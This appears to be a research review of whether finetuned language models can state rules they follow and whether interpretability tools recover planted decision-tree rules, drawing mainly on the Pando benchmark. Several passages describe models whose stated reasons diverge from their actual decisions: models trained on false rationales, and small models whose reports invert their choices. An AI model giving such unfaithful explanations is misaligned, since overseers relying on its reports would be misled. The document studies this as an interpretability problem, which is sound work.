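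In a variant without names, each training document gave three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without indicating which. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It beat the baseline at picking the two functions from a list of five, but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. GPT-4 answered such questions better on all four, although on three of them it was no better at the training task itself. A model's ability to state what it has learned therefore seems partly separate from its ability to learn it.

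The functions that GPT-3.5 could define, such as *x* + 14, have short, familiar descriptions. The car tree does too, but a depth-4 tree with up to fifteen thresholds doesn't, so GPT-3.5's success is weak evidence that a model could describe such a tree.

### Rules that models follow but cannot state

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested GPT-3 on rules about short strings of words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Each prompt contained 32 labelled strings and a new one to label. After finetuning, the model labelled over 90% of new strings correctly for each of ten types of rule, even when the strings included traps such as a misspelt key word. But when the researchers asked it to write down the rule, none of its 200 answers was correct.

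They then trained the model on correct explanations for nine types of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. The model still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten types, and it was right more than 15% of the time for only one. It did better when it only had to choose between a right and a wrong statement, beating chance on about half of the types before training on such choices and on nine of the ten afterward.

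The model failed even with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, so the difficulty wasn't just in getting a rule out of its weights. GPT-3's weakness at answering questions may be part of the explanation. GPT-4, without finetuning, correctly stated 72% of the rules of the types it applied best, compared with 7% for GPT-3. The finetuned model may also have followed slightly different rules that are harder to put into words. When Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of trap out of training, the model scored above 90% on that trap for only three of the ten types of rule.

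Finetuning can also make a model worse at stating a rule while teaching it to follow that rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), finetuning on examples raised a model's compliance with constraints on ingredients from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A different method, which rewarded the model for avoiding the restricted ingredients, produced the same compliance and a listing score of 0.07. According to the paper, the reward had taught the model to suppress the ingredients' names, which would also make it hard to list them.

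The model still had some access to what it had learned. Its self-reports were better than a classifier that read its internal values at predicting which ingredients it would avoid. A planted tree may be easier to report in this respect, since the rule doesn't forbid the model from mentioning any of the tree's fields.

### Reported and actual preferences

A numeric rule lets researchers measure how accurate a report is instead of just marking it right or wrong. *Self-Interpretability* used 100 invented decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were finetuned on 50 choices by each decision-maker and were never shown the weights.

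They then estimated the weights the models were using from 5,000 new choices, and separately asked the models to report them. In both models, the estimated weights closely matched the planted ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The reported weights matched the estimated ones less well, with correlations of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Reports from the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same estimated weights, so common sense explains very little of the result.

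The researchers then trained each model to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This suggests that the models learned something more general than how to recite planted weights.

A decision tree would be harder to report as a set of weights, because some trees have no equivalent additive score. A model could follow such a tree perfectly and still have no accurate weights to report.

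### Learning to choose before learning to report

More recent work follows both abilities during training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family and tracked how closely the reported weights matched the ones behind the choices. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, they compared two stages of the same training run:

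| Training step | Match between choices and planted weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000 the model had largely learned the preferences but could hardly report them. By step 3,000 it reported them well, though it had never been trained on such reports. Anyone who questioned it at step 1,000 could easily have concluded that it hadn't learned the preferences.

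The way Atkinson and colleagues asked for the rule also affected how accurately the model reported it. When they let the model reason in writing first, its early reports stayed fairly accurate, although they checked this in only one training run. In some cases where a model seems unable to state a rule, it may therefore just need to reason before answering.

Model size affected how accurately the models reported their weights more than it affected their choices. The choices of all five models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, eventually matched the planted weights at about 0.9, but only the largest model showed signs of reporting those weights accurately. The reports from the 4 and 8 billion parameter models tended to be the reverse of their choices, and the researchers can't explain why. Relying on those reports would have been worse than ignoring them, even though nobody had trained the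 models to mislead.

Where a model stores its learned preferences also seems to affect whether it can report them. The 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all forty layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first ten, fifteen or twenty. They suspect that the network has to store a preference early enough for the later layers to put it into words. If so, two models could apply the same rule equally well but differ in whether they can state it.

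### Whether the report comes from the rule

An accurate report might still be unconnected to the decision. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by training 32 pairs of models on the same choices, so that one model in each pair reported accurately and the other didn't. They scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, which is evidence that accurate reports tend to share a cause with the choices. However, the two groups overlapped, so low similarity doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong. They point out that a model with an accurate report and low similarity might be producing the report by a process unrelated to its choices.

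Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard for introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They argue that a model's report must depend on internal information that can't be inferred from the input, which they call privileged access, and that the model must represent its own internal states as such, instead of merely using them. They re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal values, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did just as well. They say *Self-Interpretability* has strong controls against guessing from the input, but note, as that paper does, that the models may have stored a description of their preferences during training instead of inspecting anything when asked.

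That objection weakens claims about introspection more than it weakens the argument about internalisation. If nobody gave the model the description, the model must have formed it from the examples, even if it now just recites it. But the model may not use the stored description to make its decisions, so the description can show that training extracted the rule without showing that the model uses it.

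Another useful check is to compare a model's self-reports with predictions based on other models. In one experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), finetuning improved a model's self-reports, but it also improved predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models. The finetuned model had become more typical, so generic statements about language models fitted it better. A randomly drawn tree largely avoids this problem, because other models are unlikely to follow it.

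### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, looked for privileged access by training different models to explain the same target model. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question. The explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target model's answer, and what the new answer would be. They determined the correct explanations by running the target model again without the hint.

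When the target was Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of that model got 83.4% of the explanations exactly right. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size, got 58.1% after the same training. Qwen3-8B without this training got 8.9%, mostly because it rarely predicted that the hint would make a difference. In a second task, the models predicted what would happen if someone replaced some of the target's internal values. The trained copy scored 64.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1%.

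These results suggest that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, but the advantage may come more from the explainer being similar to the target than from being the same model. In a third task, describing what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The target also stayed fixed while training changed the copy that explained it, so the copy was describing an earlier version of itself.

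The question about hints is similar to one a researcher could ask about a planted tree, such as whether the answer would change if the used car were new. Training a model to answer would require many cases in which the researcher had already changed a field and recorded the result. The training would therefore be most useful if the model could then explain rules that weren't part of it, as models did to some extent in the tests with preference weights.

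### Continuing "yes, because"

Zhong and colleagues ask the finetuned model for the reason behind each decision instead of the whole rule. They take its answer to each of the ten inputs, add the word "because", and let the model continue for ten tokens (short pieces of text). GPT-5.1 receives these continuations along with the ten labelled inputs and writes a rule as before. The table compares its scores with and without the reasons, averaged over depths 1 to 4, for models trained without rationales, with true rationales, or with false ones.

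| Rationales in training | Accuracy, answers only (%) | Accuracy with reasons (%) | Field F1, answers only | Field F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| True | 73.0 | 81.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 56.2 |

True reasons raised accuracy by almost nine points, far more than the uncertainty of about two points in each score. The gain wasn't larger partly because each reason describes only one path through the tree, and ten random inputs don't reach every path of a deep tree. The ten-token limit probably also cut off many reasons that named several fields.

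False reasons lowered accuracy by about two points, which is within the uncertainty. They also lowered field F1 by eight points, which is a clearer drop. GPT-5.1 named fields from the false tree at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. None of the other methods that Zhong and colleagues tested showed a significant bias towards these fields. The false reasons might have done more harm if GPT-5.1 hadn't also had the ten labels, which sometimes contradict them.

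The same pattern appeared when they trained car models on one fixed sentence format or on lists of fields. True reasons again raised accuracy by about eight points, and false ones lowered it by two to five.

### Models that never trained on reasons

The models in the first row are the closest to the original argument, because no training text gave them a reason to repeat. Here are their scores at each depth, with 90% confidence intervals:

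| Depth | Answers only (%) | With reasons (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 ± 2.8 | 97.0 ± 1.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 ± 4.9 | 87.1 ± 4.4 | +3.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 ± 3.4 | 64.2 ± 3.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 57.2 ± 2.1 | 57.3 ± 2.2 | +0.1 |

The gain at depth 2 could be noise. If the two scores were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to +10 points. Both scores come from the same models and the same ten inputs, so comparing them model by model would be more precise, but the published intervals aren't based on that comparison.

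Two smaller sets of car models make the gain more believable. Zhong and colleagues trained these models on a mixture of car examples and general text, again without rationales. At depth 2, the reasons raised accuracy from 83.7% to 88.5% in one set and from 80.9% to 92.5% in the other. At depth 3, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.0% in the first set and stayed at about 67% in the second.

One possible explanation is that the reasons sometimes name a single relevant field. At depth 1, the ten answers alone are usually enough to identify the field. At depth 2, many trees depend mainly or entirely on one field, so a hint about it can be enough. At depth 3, GPT-5.1 would still have to find the other fields and the thresholds. The field scores at depth 4 fit this account. With the reasons, 60% of the fields GPT-5.1 named were relevant, up from 50%, but its predictions were no better.

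The printed examples of these reasons can look more like accurate self-reports than they are. One model follows a tree that uses only fuel economy, and its reasons include "no, because the mpg is 35". This example comes from a later version of the method, which first measures which field influenced the answer most. If one field clearly stands out, the software adds that field's name after "because". The scores printed for this car meet that condition, so the model apparently supplied only the number, which it could copy from the input.

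Where no field stood out, the reasons are much weaker. One is empty, and two others, from a model whose tree uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain, are "it is not a 2015 black" and "it is not a 2022 white". Both seem to repeat the opening of the car's description, which gives the year and then the colour. These models could still apply their trees to new inputs, even when their stated reasons revealed little about the trees.

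These models have two billion parameters, far fewer than the model whose reports became accurate in the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, so their failure to state a rule is not surprising. Narrow training on one-word answers may also have made them worse at giving reasons.

### What a trained rationale is evidence of

Models trained on true rationales gave useful reasons, but this doesn't show that they could observe how they decide. Finetuning raises the probability of both the label and the rationale in each training answer, but it doesn't require the model to use the computation behind one to produce the other.

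Models trained on false rationales learned one tree for answering and another for explaining. If a researcher replaced the true rationales in the training data with false ones, the model would give false reasons but the same labels. The reasons are therefore good evidence of what the training text said, but they match the model's decision only if whoever wrote that text made them match.

A model can even write out correct paths through the planted tree but not use them when it answers directly, as Cahlik and colleagues showed with their jointly trained models.

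An investigator can check a stated reason by treating it as a prediction. If the model's stated reason for refusing a request is that the risk is above 70, lowering the risk to 60 while keeping the other fields the same should be able to change the answer. A reason that passes many such checks accurately describes the model's behaviour, regardless of how the model produced that reason.

Finding out where the model's stated reason comes from takes a different experiment. A researcher could take a model trained on true rationales with a risk limit of 70 and train it further on labels alone, with the limit moved to 80. If its answers then change at 80 but its reasons still cite 70, the reasons are stored text. If its reasons also cite 80, they probably draw on the same information as the decision. The test would work only if the model still gave reasons after the extra training.

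## Looking for the rule inside the model

A model's stated reasons may be stored text with no link to its decisions. An investigator with white-box access can instead examine what happens inside the model between the input and the answer. To see whether this helps, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the usual ten inputs and answers, plus the output of one tool run on the finetuned model with the same ten inputs. They compared its score with its score when given only the inputs and answers.

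### Five tools

Gradient attribution starts from the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The model represents each token of the input as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the difference in scores would change if those numbers changed slightly. Zhong and colleagues add up the size of the gradient at each token in a field. A high total means the answer is sensitive to that field.

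Relevance patching, or RelP, is meant to make such scores less noisy. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed it in *RelP* as a faster substitute for activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Repeating this for every part of a large model is slow. Gradients can estimate all the results at once, but the estimates are often poor. RelP does a similar backward calculation with simplified rules, such as treating the attention weights as fixed. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for RelP. Pando uses RelP to score the input tokens and adds up the scores by field.

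A language model passes its internal values through a series of layers, then converts the final values into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the values from earlier layers. GPT-5.1 received the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each of the model's 26 layers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's values with a few active features out of thousands. Each feature usually has an automatically written description, such as "car brands and models". Circuit tracing connects features like these into a graph from the input to the answer, with a number on each link showing how strongly one feature raises or lowers the next. Zhong and colleagues had to cut their graphs to about 200,000 tokens to fit them into GPT-5.1's input.

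### What the tools add to ten answers

The table shows average and depth-4 results for models trained without rationales. The average accuracies are uncertain by about two points either way.

| Added to the ten answers | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy at depth 4 (%) | Field F1 | Field F1 at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 57.2 | 61.6 | 34.0 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 60.8 | 78.4 | 56.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 58.6 | 73.6 | 48.3 |
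| Logit lens | 74.6 | 56.6 | 62.1 | 32.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 38.0 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 37.3 |

Gradients added about three points of accuracy and RelP almost five. The other tools added nothing measurable. The pattern was similar for models trained with rationales, although asking for reasons worked better than any tool when the rationales were true. RelP helped most when GPT-5.1 had little other evidence, and its lead grew to about ten points with three answers instead of ten.

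Part of the gain may arise because GPT-5.1 doesn't make full use of the answers. The vote over consistent trees, which doesn't use the model's internals, scored 77.1% on the same models. That is most of the way to the gradient score and nearly halfway to the RelP score. For models trained with false rationales, the vote scored 78.5% and RelP 78.7%. The vote relies on the fact that the rule is a shallow tree, so the fairest comparison would give GPT-5.1 that information too.

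At depth 4, accuracy stays between 57% and 61% whichever tool GPT-5.1 has, but RelP raises field F1 from 34.0 with the answers alone to 56.7. Judging by the precision and recall that Zhong and colleagues report, GPT-5.1 names a little over two fields either way, of which about one is right without RelP and nearly two with it.

At this depth, ten random inputs miss about half of the sixteen leaves, so knowing the fields isn't enough to predict the model's answers. At depth 2, ten inputs usually reach all four leaves, and the main difficulty is working out which fields to look at. This may be why RelP's largest gain in accuracy, 6.5 points, came at depth 2.

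GPT-5.1 also doesn't use all of the tool's information. When it wrote the rule about white cars with front-wheel drive, it left out horsepower, which had the second-highest average score of the ten fields, probably because its prompt included an instruction to start simple. The scores weren't decisive either, since colour scored 7.7 and year, which is irrelevant, scored 6.3.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. Claude Code tested 78 versions, and the best beat RelP by one or two points, a margin mostly within the uncertainty. Sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and other internal values did not help.

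### A field can be present without being used

To find out why some tools help and others don't, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores without GPT-5.1, using 80 car models and the five fields with two values. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depends on which field a score belongs to, and how much more depends on whether that field is in the planted rule.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is (%) | Explained by being in the rule (%) |
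|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradients | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 2.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 32.9 | 0.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The field's value, such as new or used, explained at most 2% for any tool. Circuit tracing wasn't part of this analysis.

In one example, the model's rule is to buy only used cars, and the input is a used white 2016 BMW at $37,259. The sparse autoencoder's list includes a feature labeled "describing condition", which matches the rule, but "certain model year" has almost the same score and "car brands and models" has a slightly lower one. These features are active because the sentence mentions a condition, a year and a brand, so the list doesn't show which of them the rule depends on.

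The averages over all 80 models confirm this. With the version that favours rare features, descriptions mentioning condition came up about 110 times per input in models whose rule ignored condition, and 123 times in models whose rule used it. Descriptions mentioning colour never came up, even in models that relied on colour. For the same BMW, the logit lens ranked "yes" first by layer 12, but GPT-5.1 already had that answer, and the token doesn't show why the finetuned model chose it.

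RelP did rank condition first for this car, but only narrowly. The table compares its scores with the average scores for models that use each field and for models that ignore it.

| Field | Score for the BMW | Average if the rule ignores the field | Average if the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 7.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Price | 6.8 | 7.3 | 15.7 |
| Year | 4.8 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Horsepower | 3.7 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
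| Interior | 3.1 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Colour | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

Price scores highly even when it is irrelevant, probably because the score is a sum over tokens and long numbers have more of them. The price score of 6.8 is slightly below its usual level, while the condition score is three times its usual level in models that ignore condition. An auditor could make this correction with many known models for comparison, but the two scores would look similar to an auditor who had only a single unknown model.

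Comparing each field only with itself removes this problem. If we pick one model that uses a field and one that doesn't, RelP scores the field higher in the first model about 90% of the time, and gradients do so 85% of the time. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder do so about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

These results may partly reflect how well the tools fit the task. Pando's inputs name each field in separate words, which suits methods that score words. But the sparse autoencoders come from the original Gemma model and may miss whatever finetuning changed.

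### The most a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions. Let *D* be the ten inputs with their answers, *V* the model's stated reasons, *W* the output of the tool, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

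The term *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the ten answers, the reasons and the new input. If the tool only repeats what that person could already work out, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve the best prediction. A fair test therefore has to give every investigator the same answers and reasons.

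The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the right side, suppose the best predictor assigns probability *p* to "yes". It gives the more likely answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. More information can raise this only by changing *p*, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far *p* can move on average for a given amount of information.

This limit rules out very little unless the tool's extra information is close to zero. A gain of five percentage points requires an *I* of only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, which is less than a hundredth of a bit.

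It also concerns the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 isn't. GPT-5.1 could fail to use the information one tool provides, while another tool could raise GPT-5.1's score just by drawing attention to a pattern already visible in the ten answers. The comparison of scores is therefore better evidence for RelP than the gain in accuracy, because it shows that RelP responds to the rule regardless of who reads the output.

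### What ordinary training had damaged

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported how 80 of the car models differed from versions they had retrained with preference optimisation on the same trees. The originals kept 85.7% of the base model's score for conversation, but their written reasoning had changed more. On school maths problems, a language model judge that had seen a few examples could tell the originals' reasoning from the base model's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. That equals 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the base model. For the retrained models, the judge was right only 53% to 58% of the time.

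Wang and colleagues show one original model that produced no text when asked to explain a decision, and investigators did worse with it than with its retrained counterpart. This matters for Pando's results because the case for looking inside a model is strongest when asking it yields nothing useful. Here, asking may have failed because the model was trained only on one-word answers, and an undamaged model with the same rule might have produced a useful explanation.

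Zhong and colleagues tried to protect the models' abilities by mixing general text into the training data, and found that the weaker tools still didn't help. But the mixture seems to have made the damage worse. Wang and colleagues tested one mixed model at each of depths 1 to 3. Those trained partly on web text scored about 4.7 for conversation, compared with 6.4 to 6.7 for the ordinary models and 7.5 for the base model. So the experiment by Zhong and colleagues can't show how the tools would do on undamaged models.

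Wang and colleagues then used nine methods to try to recover the rule from both versions of each model. The logit lens improved most on models that regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Changes in the four measures of the model's condition explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what depth explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link to these changes, which depended on a few models, and the other methods showed no reliable link.

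Comparing two models with the same tree matters here because some trees are much simpler than their depth suggests. Simple trees are easier to recover, and learning them does less damage to a model's general abilities. As a result, among the original models, those with better general abilities were also easier to work out from the answers alone, although someone who sees only ten labels can't benefit from a model's general knowledge. This correlation almost disappeared once Wang and colleagues accounted for how well a single field predicts the label.

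One depth-3 model illustrates the improvement. Its tree uses brand, seats and price, and it usually rejects BMWs. After retraining, the average rank of the token "BMW" in the logit lens rose from about 23 to about 8 for the six BMWs the model rejected, and the token disappeared from the list for the two it accepted. Before retraining, GPT-5.1 mostly wrote rules about price alone. Afterward, it mostly wrote rules about brand and price, and the accuracy of its rules rose from 56% to 76%.

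The published figures for this tree are hard to reconcile, though. They imply that brand alone predicts about 84% of the labels, yet they give 56% as the most any single field can predict. Scores for a single model are also noisy, and five runs of the RelP investigator on another depth-3 model ranged from 47% to 87%.

The link between ability and the logit lens concerns which models improved more than others, and Wang and colleagues note that this link is a correlation. It doesn't show that the logit lens would work better than the answers alone on healthy models.

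### Other training, other results

Finetuned models may also be too easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were finetuned from. Even on random web text, the differences in internal values revealed the subject of the finetuning. An AI investigator given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

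The car models don't seem to have this weakness. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar test, only about 1.4% of the tokens it produced were related to the task. Such a trace would also be of limited use with a planted tree, because knowing that a model had trained on car purchases wouldn't show whether it uses condition or colour.

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of four white-box tools still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the habit, tool and base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the one habit they retested.

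Models that learned the habit during normal preference training were often among the hardest to interpret, as were many that learned it by imitating another model's answers. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal values, led to the right habit in an average of 41.1% of cases for all directly trained models, but only 10.8% for those that learned it in normal preference training. The average was 16.3% for all the imitators and 5.6% for those that imitated a model trained with preference optimisation.

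The two studies seem to disagree about whether preference optimisation makes a model harder to read. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these models, the ones trained that way were usually easier to read with the logit lens. The results probably differ because the reanalysis used the finetuned model's own internal values, while the main comparison by Szablewski and colleagues used differences from the original model. A training method that changes a model less could leave it more fluent and its internal values easier to interpret, but could also produce smaller differences to find.

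Pando relies on one base model and mainly one training method, so its ranking of tools may not hold for models trained in other ways. The results from Szablewski and colleagues are a reason to repeat Pando's comparison with other training methods. They don't show how that comparison would turn out, because the team studied habits rather than decision rules and didn't test gradients or RelP.

### Compact rules for ordinary classifiers

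Most finetuned classifiers have no planted rule. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to find short rules that reproduce such models' decisions. Each of their six main classifiers had 0.8 billion parameters and was finetuned for one task: spam, sentiment, formality, film reviews, toxicity or sarcasm.

J-Miner uses the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. For each text, it lists the words that score highest in the classifier's middle and later layers. Each listed word becomes a yes/no variable for whether it appears on a given text's list. J-Miner picks the variables whose frequency differs most between the classifier's two labels and uses them to fit a rule to the classifier's own answers.

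J-Miner's rules matched the classifier on 76.7% of new texts with one variable and 88.8% with 16, averaged over the six tasks. Rules based on 16 words that appear in the text reached 71.7%. On the five tasks with enough usable words for larger word rules, J-Miner reached 91.6% with 16 variables and beat word rules by an average of 19 percentage points across rule sizes from 1 to 32.

The rules also reproduced many of the classifiers' errors. On the 281 test texts that a classifier got wrong, J-Miner gave the classifier's label 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the word rules.

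These classifiers evidently do more than match particular words. In one negative review, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was active at "soooo". Only about a tenth of all activations coincided with the variable's own word appearing in the text. This is evidence against the simplest surface pattern, but the classifiers could still be using a shortcut based on tone or subject. Because no rule was planted, there is no way to check whether they learned the intended distinction.

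Two differences may explain why a lens works here and not in Pando. Gao and colleagues fitted their rules to a whole set of the classifier's answers, instead of ten as in Pando. Their tasks also concern qualities that have names. "Bad" is a good label for a negative review, but no word in the vocabulary stands for a Pando condition like "at most $40,000". The choice of lens isn't the reason, since the ordinary logit lens did about as well as the Jacobian lens when Gao and colleagues compared them.

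The form of a recovered rule is weak evidence about the classifier. Gao and colleagues fitted two kinds of rule. One adds up a weight for each active variable, and it produced the 88.8% figure. The other combines at most five conditions with "and" and "or", so it could be redrawn as a small decision tree, and it averaged 86.0%. The same classifier can therefore be described as a points system or as a tree, with little difference in fidelity.

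Another of their experiments shows that a model can help reproduce most of the classifier's decisions without matching its internal values. They trained a much smaller model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, with some extra training to agree with the classifier's labels. When they fed its predictions into the same rules, fidelity rose from 88.8% to 93.3%, but the smaller model matched the classifier on all 16 variables for only 17% of texts.

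### Is there a tree inside?

None of these results shows that a model goes through a tree step by step. Gradients and RelP measure which fields affect the answer. A model that chooses a price limit according to condition and one that subtracts $20,000 from the price of new cars would both be sensitive to condition and price. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls such measurements input attribution, and reserves the term "mechanistic" for work that changes a model's internal values to test a claim about its computation.

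Finding a tree's intermediate results among the model's internal values wouldn't establish that it has learned the rule either. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to take a number, a base and a digit position and return the digit at that position. For 255 in base 16, the lowest digit is 15. The standard method is to divide the number by a power of the base, drop the fraction and take a remainder. The models were right 99.83% of the time on new combinations of number and base, and a simple readout could recover the result of the division almost perfectly from values stored at the digit-position token.

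Darade and Thorat tested whether the models used the result of the division to produce the answer. They copied what the answer received from that token in one run into another run. If this had included the result of the division, changing the number or the base in the first run should have affected the answer in the second, but it never did. Changing the digit position gave the answer for the new position 99.84% of the time. The result of the division was present at that token, but the part of the model that produced the answer took only the digit position from it. The readout had also worked fairly well on untrained networks, so some of what it found came from the input and not from anything the models had learned.

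A test for a tree would have to swap intermediate results in a similar way. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) does this with the language model Alpaca on a pricing task. It compares four possible step-by-step procedures that always give the right answer, so the answers can't distinguish them. The test takes two inputs, exchanges a true-or-false result between them in the procedure, and makes the corresponding exchange inside the model. If the procedure describes the model, both should then give the same answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* explains how to turn the rate of agreement into a score for each step.

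The car tree allows a similar test. Suppose a researcher thinks the model checks whether the price is at most $40,000 and uses the result only for used cars. They run the model on a used car and a new car, each priced at $30,000, and it answers "buy" for both. They then run it on a car priced at $65,000, take the internal values they think hold the result of the check, and copy them into the other two runs. If those values hold only the result, the answer for the used car changes to "don't buy" and the answer for the new car stays "buy". If they hold the price itself, or a price adjusted for condition, both answers change to "don't buy".

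None of these studies ran such a test on a planted tree. Pando's models would be good candidates, since the tree's intermediate results are known for every input. The hard part is finding where in the model each result might be. A search flexible enough to find it may also find a match for a different procedure, so the researcher would also need to test whether the subtraction rule fits worse.
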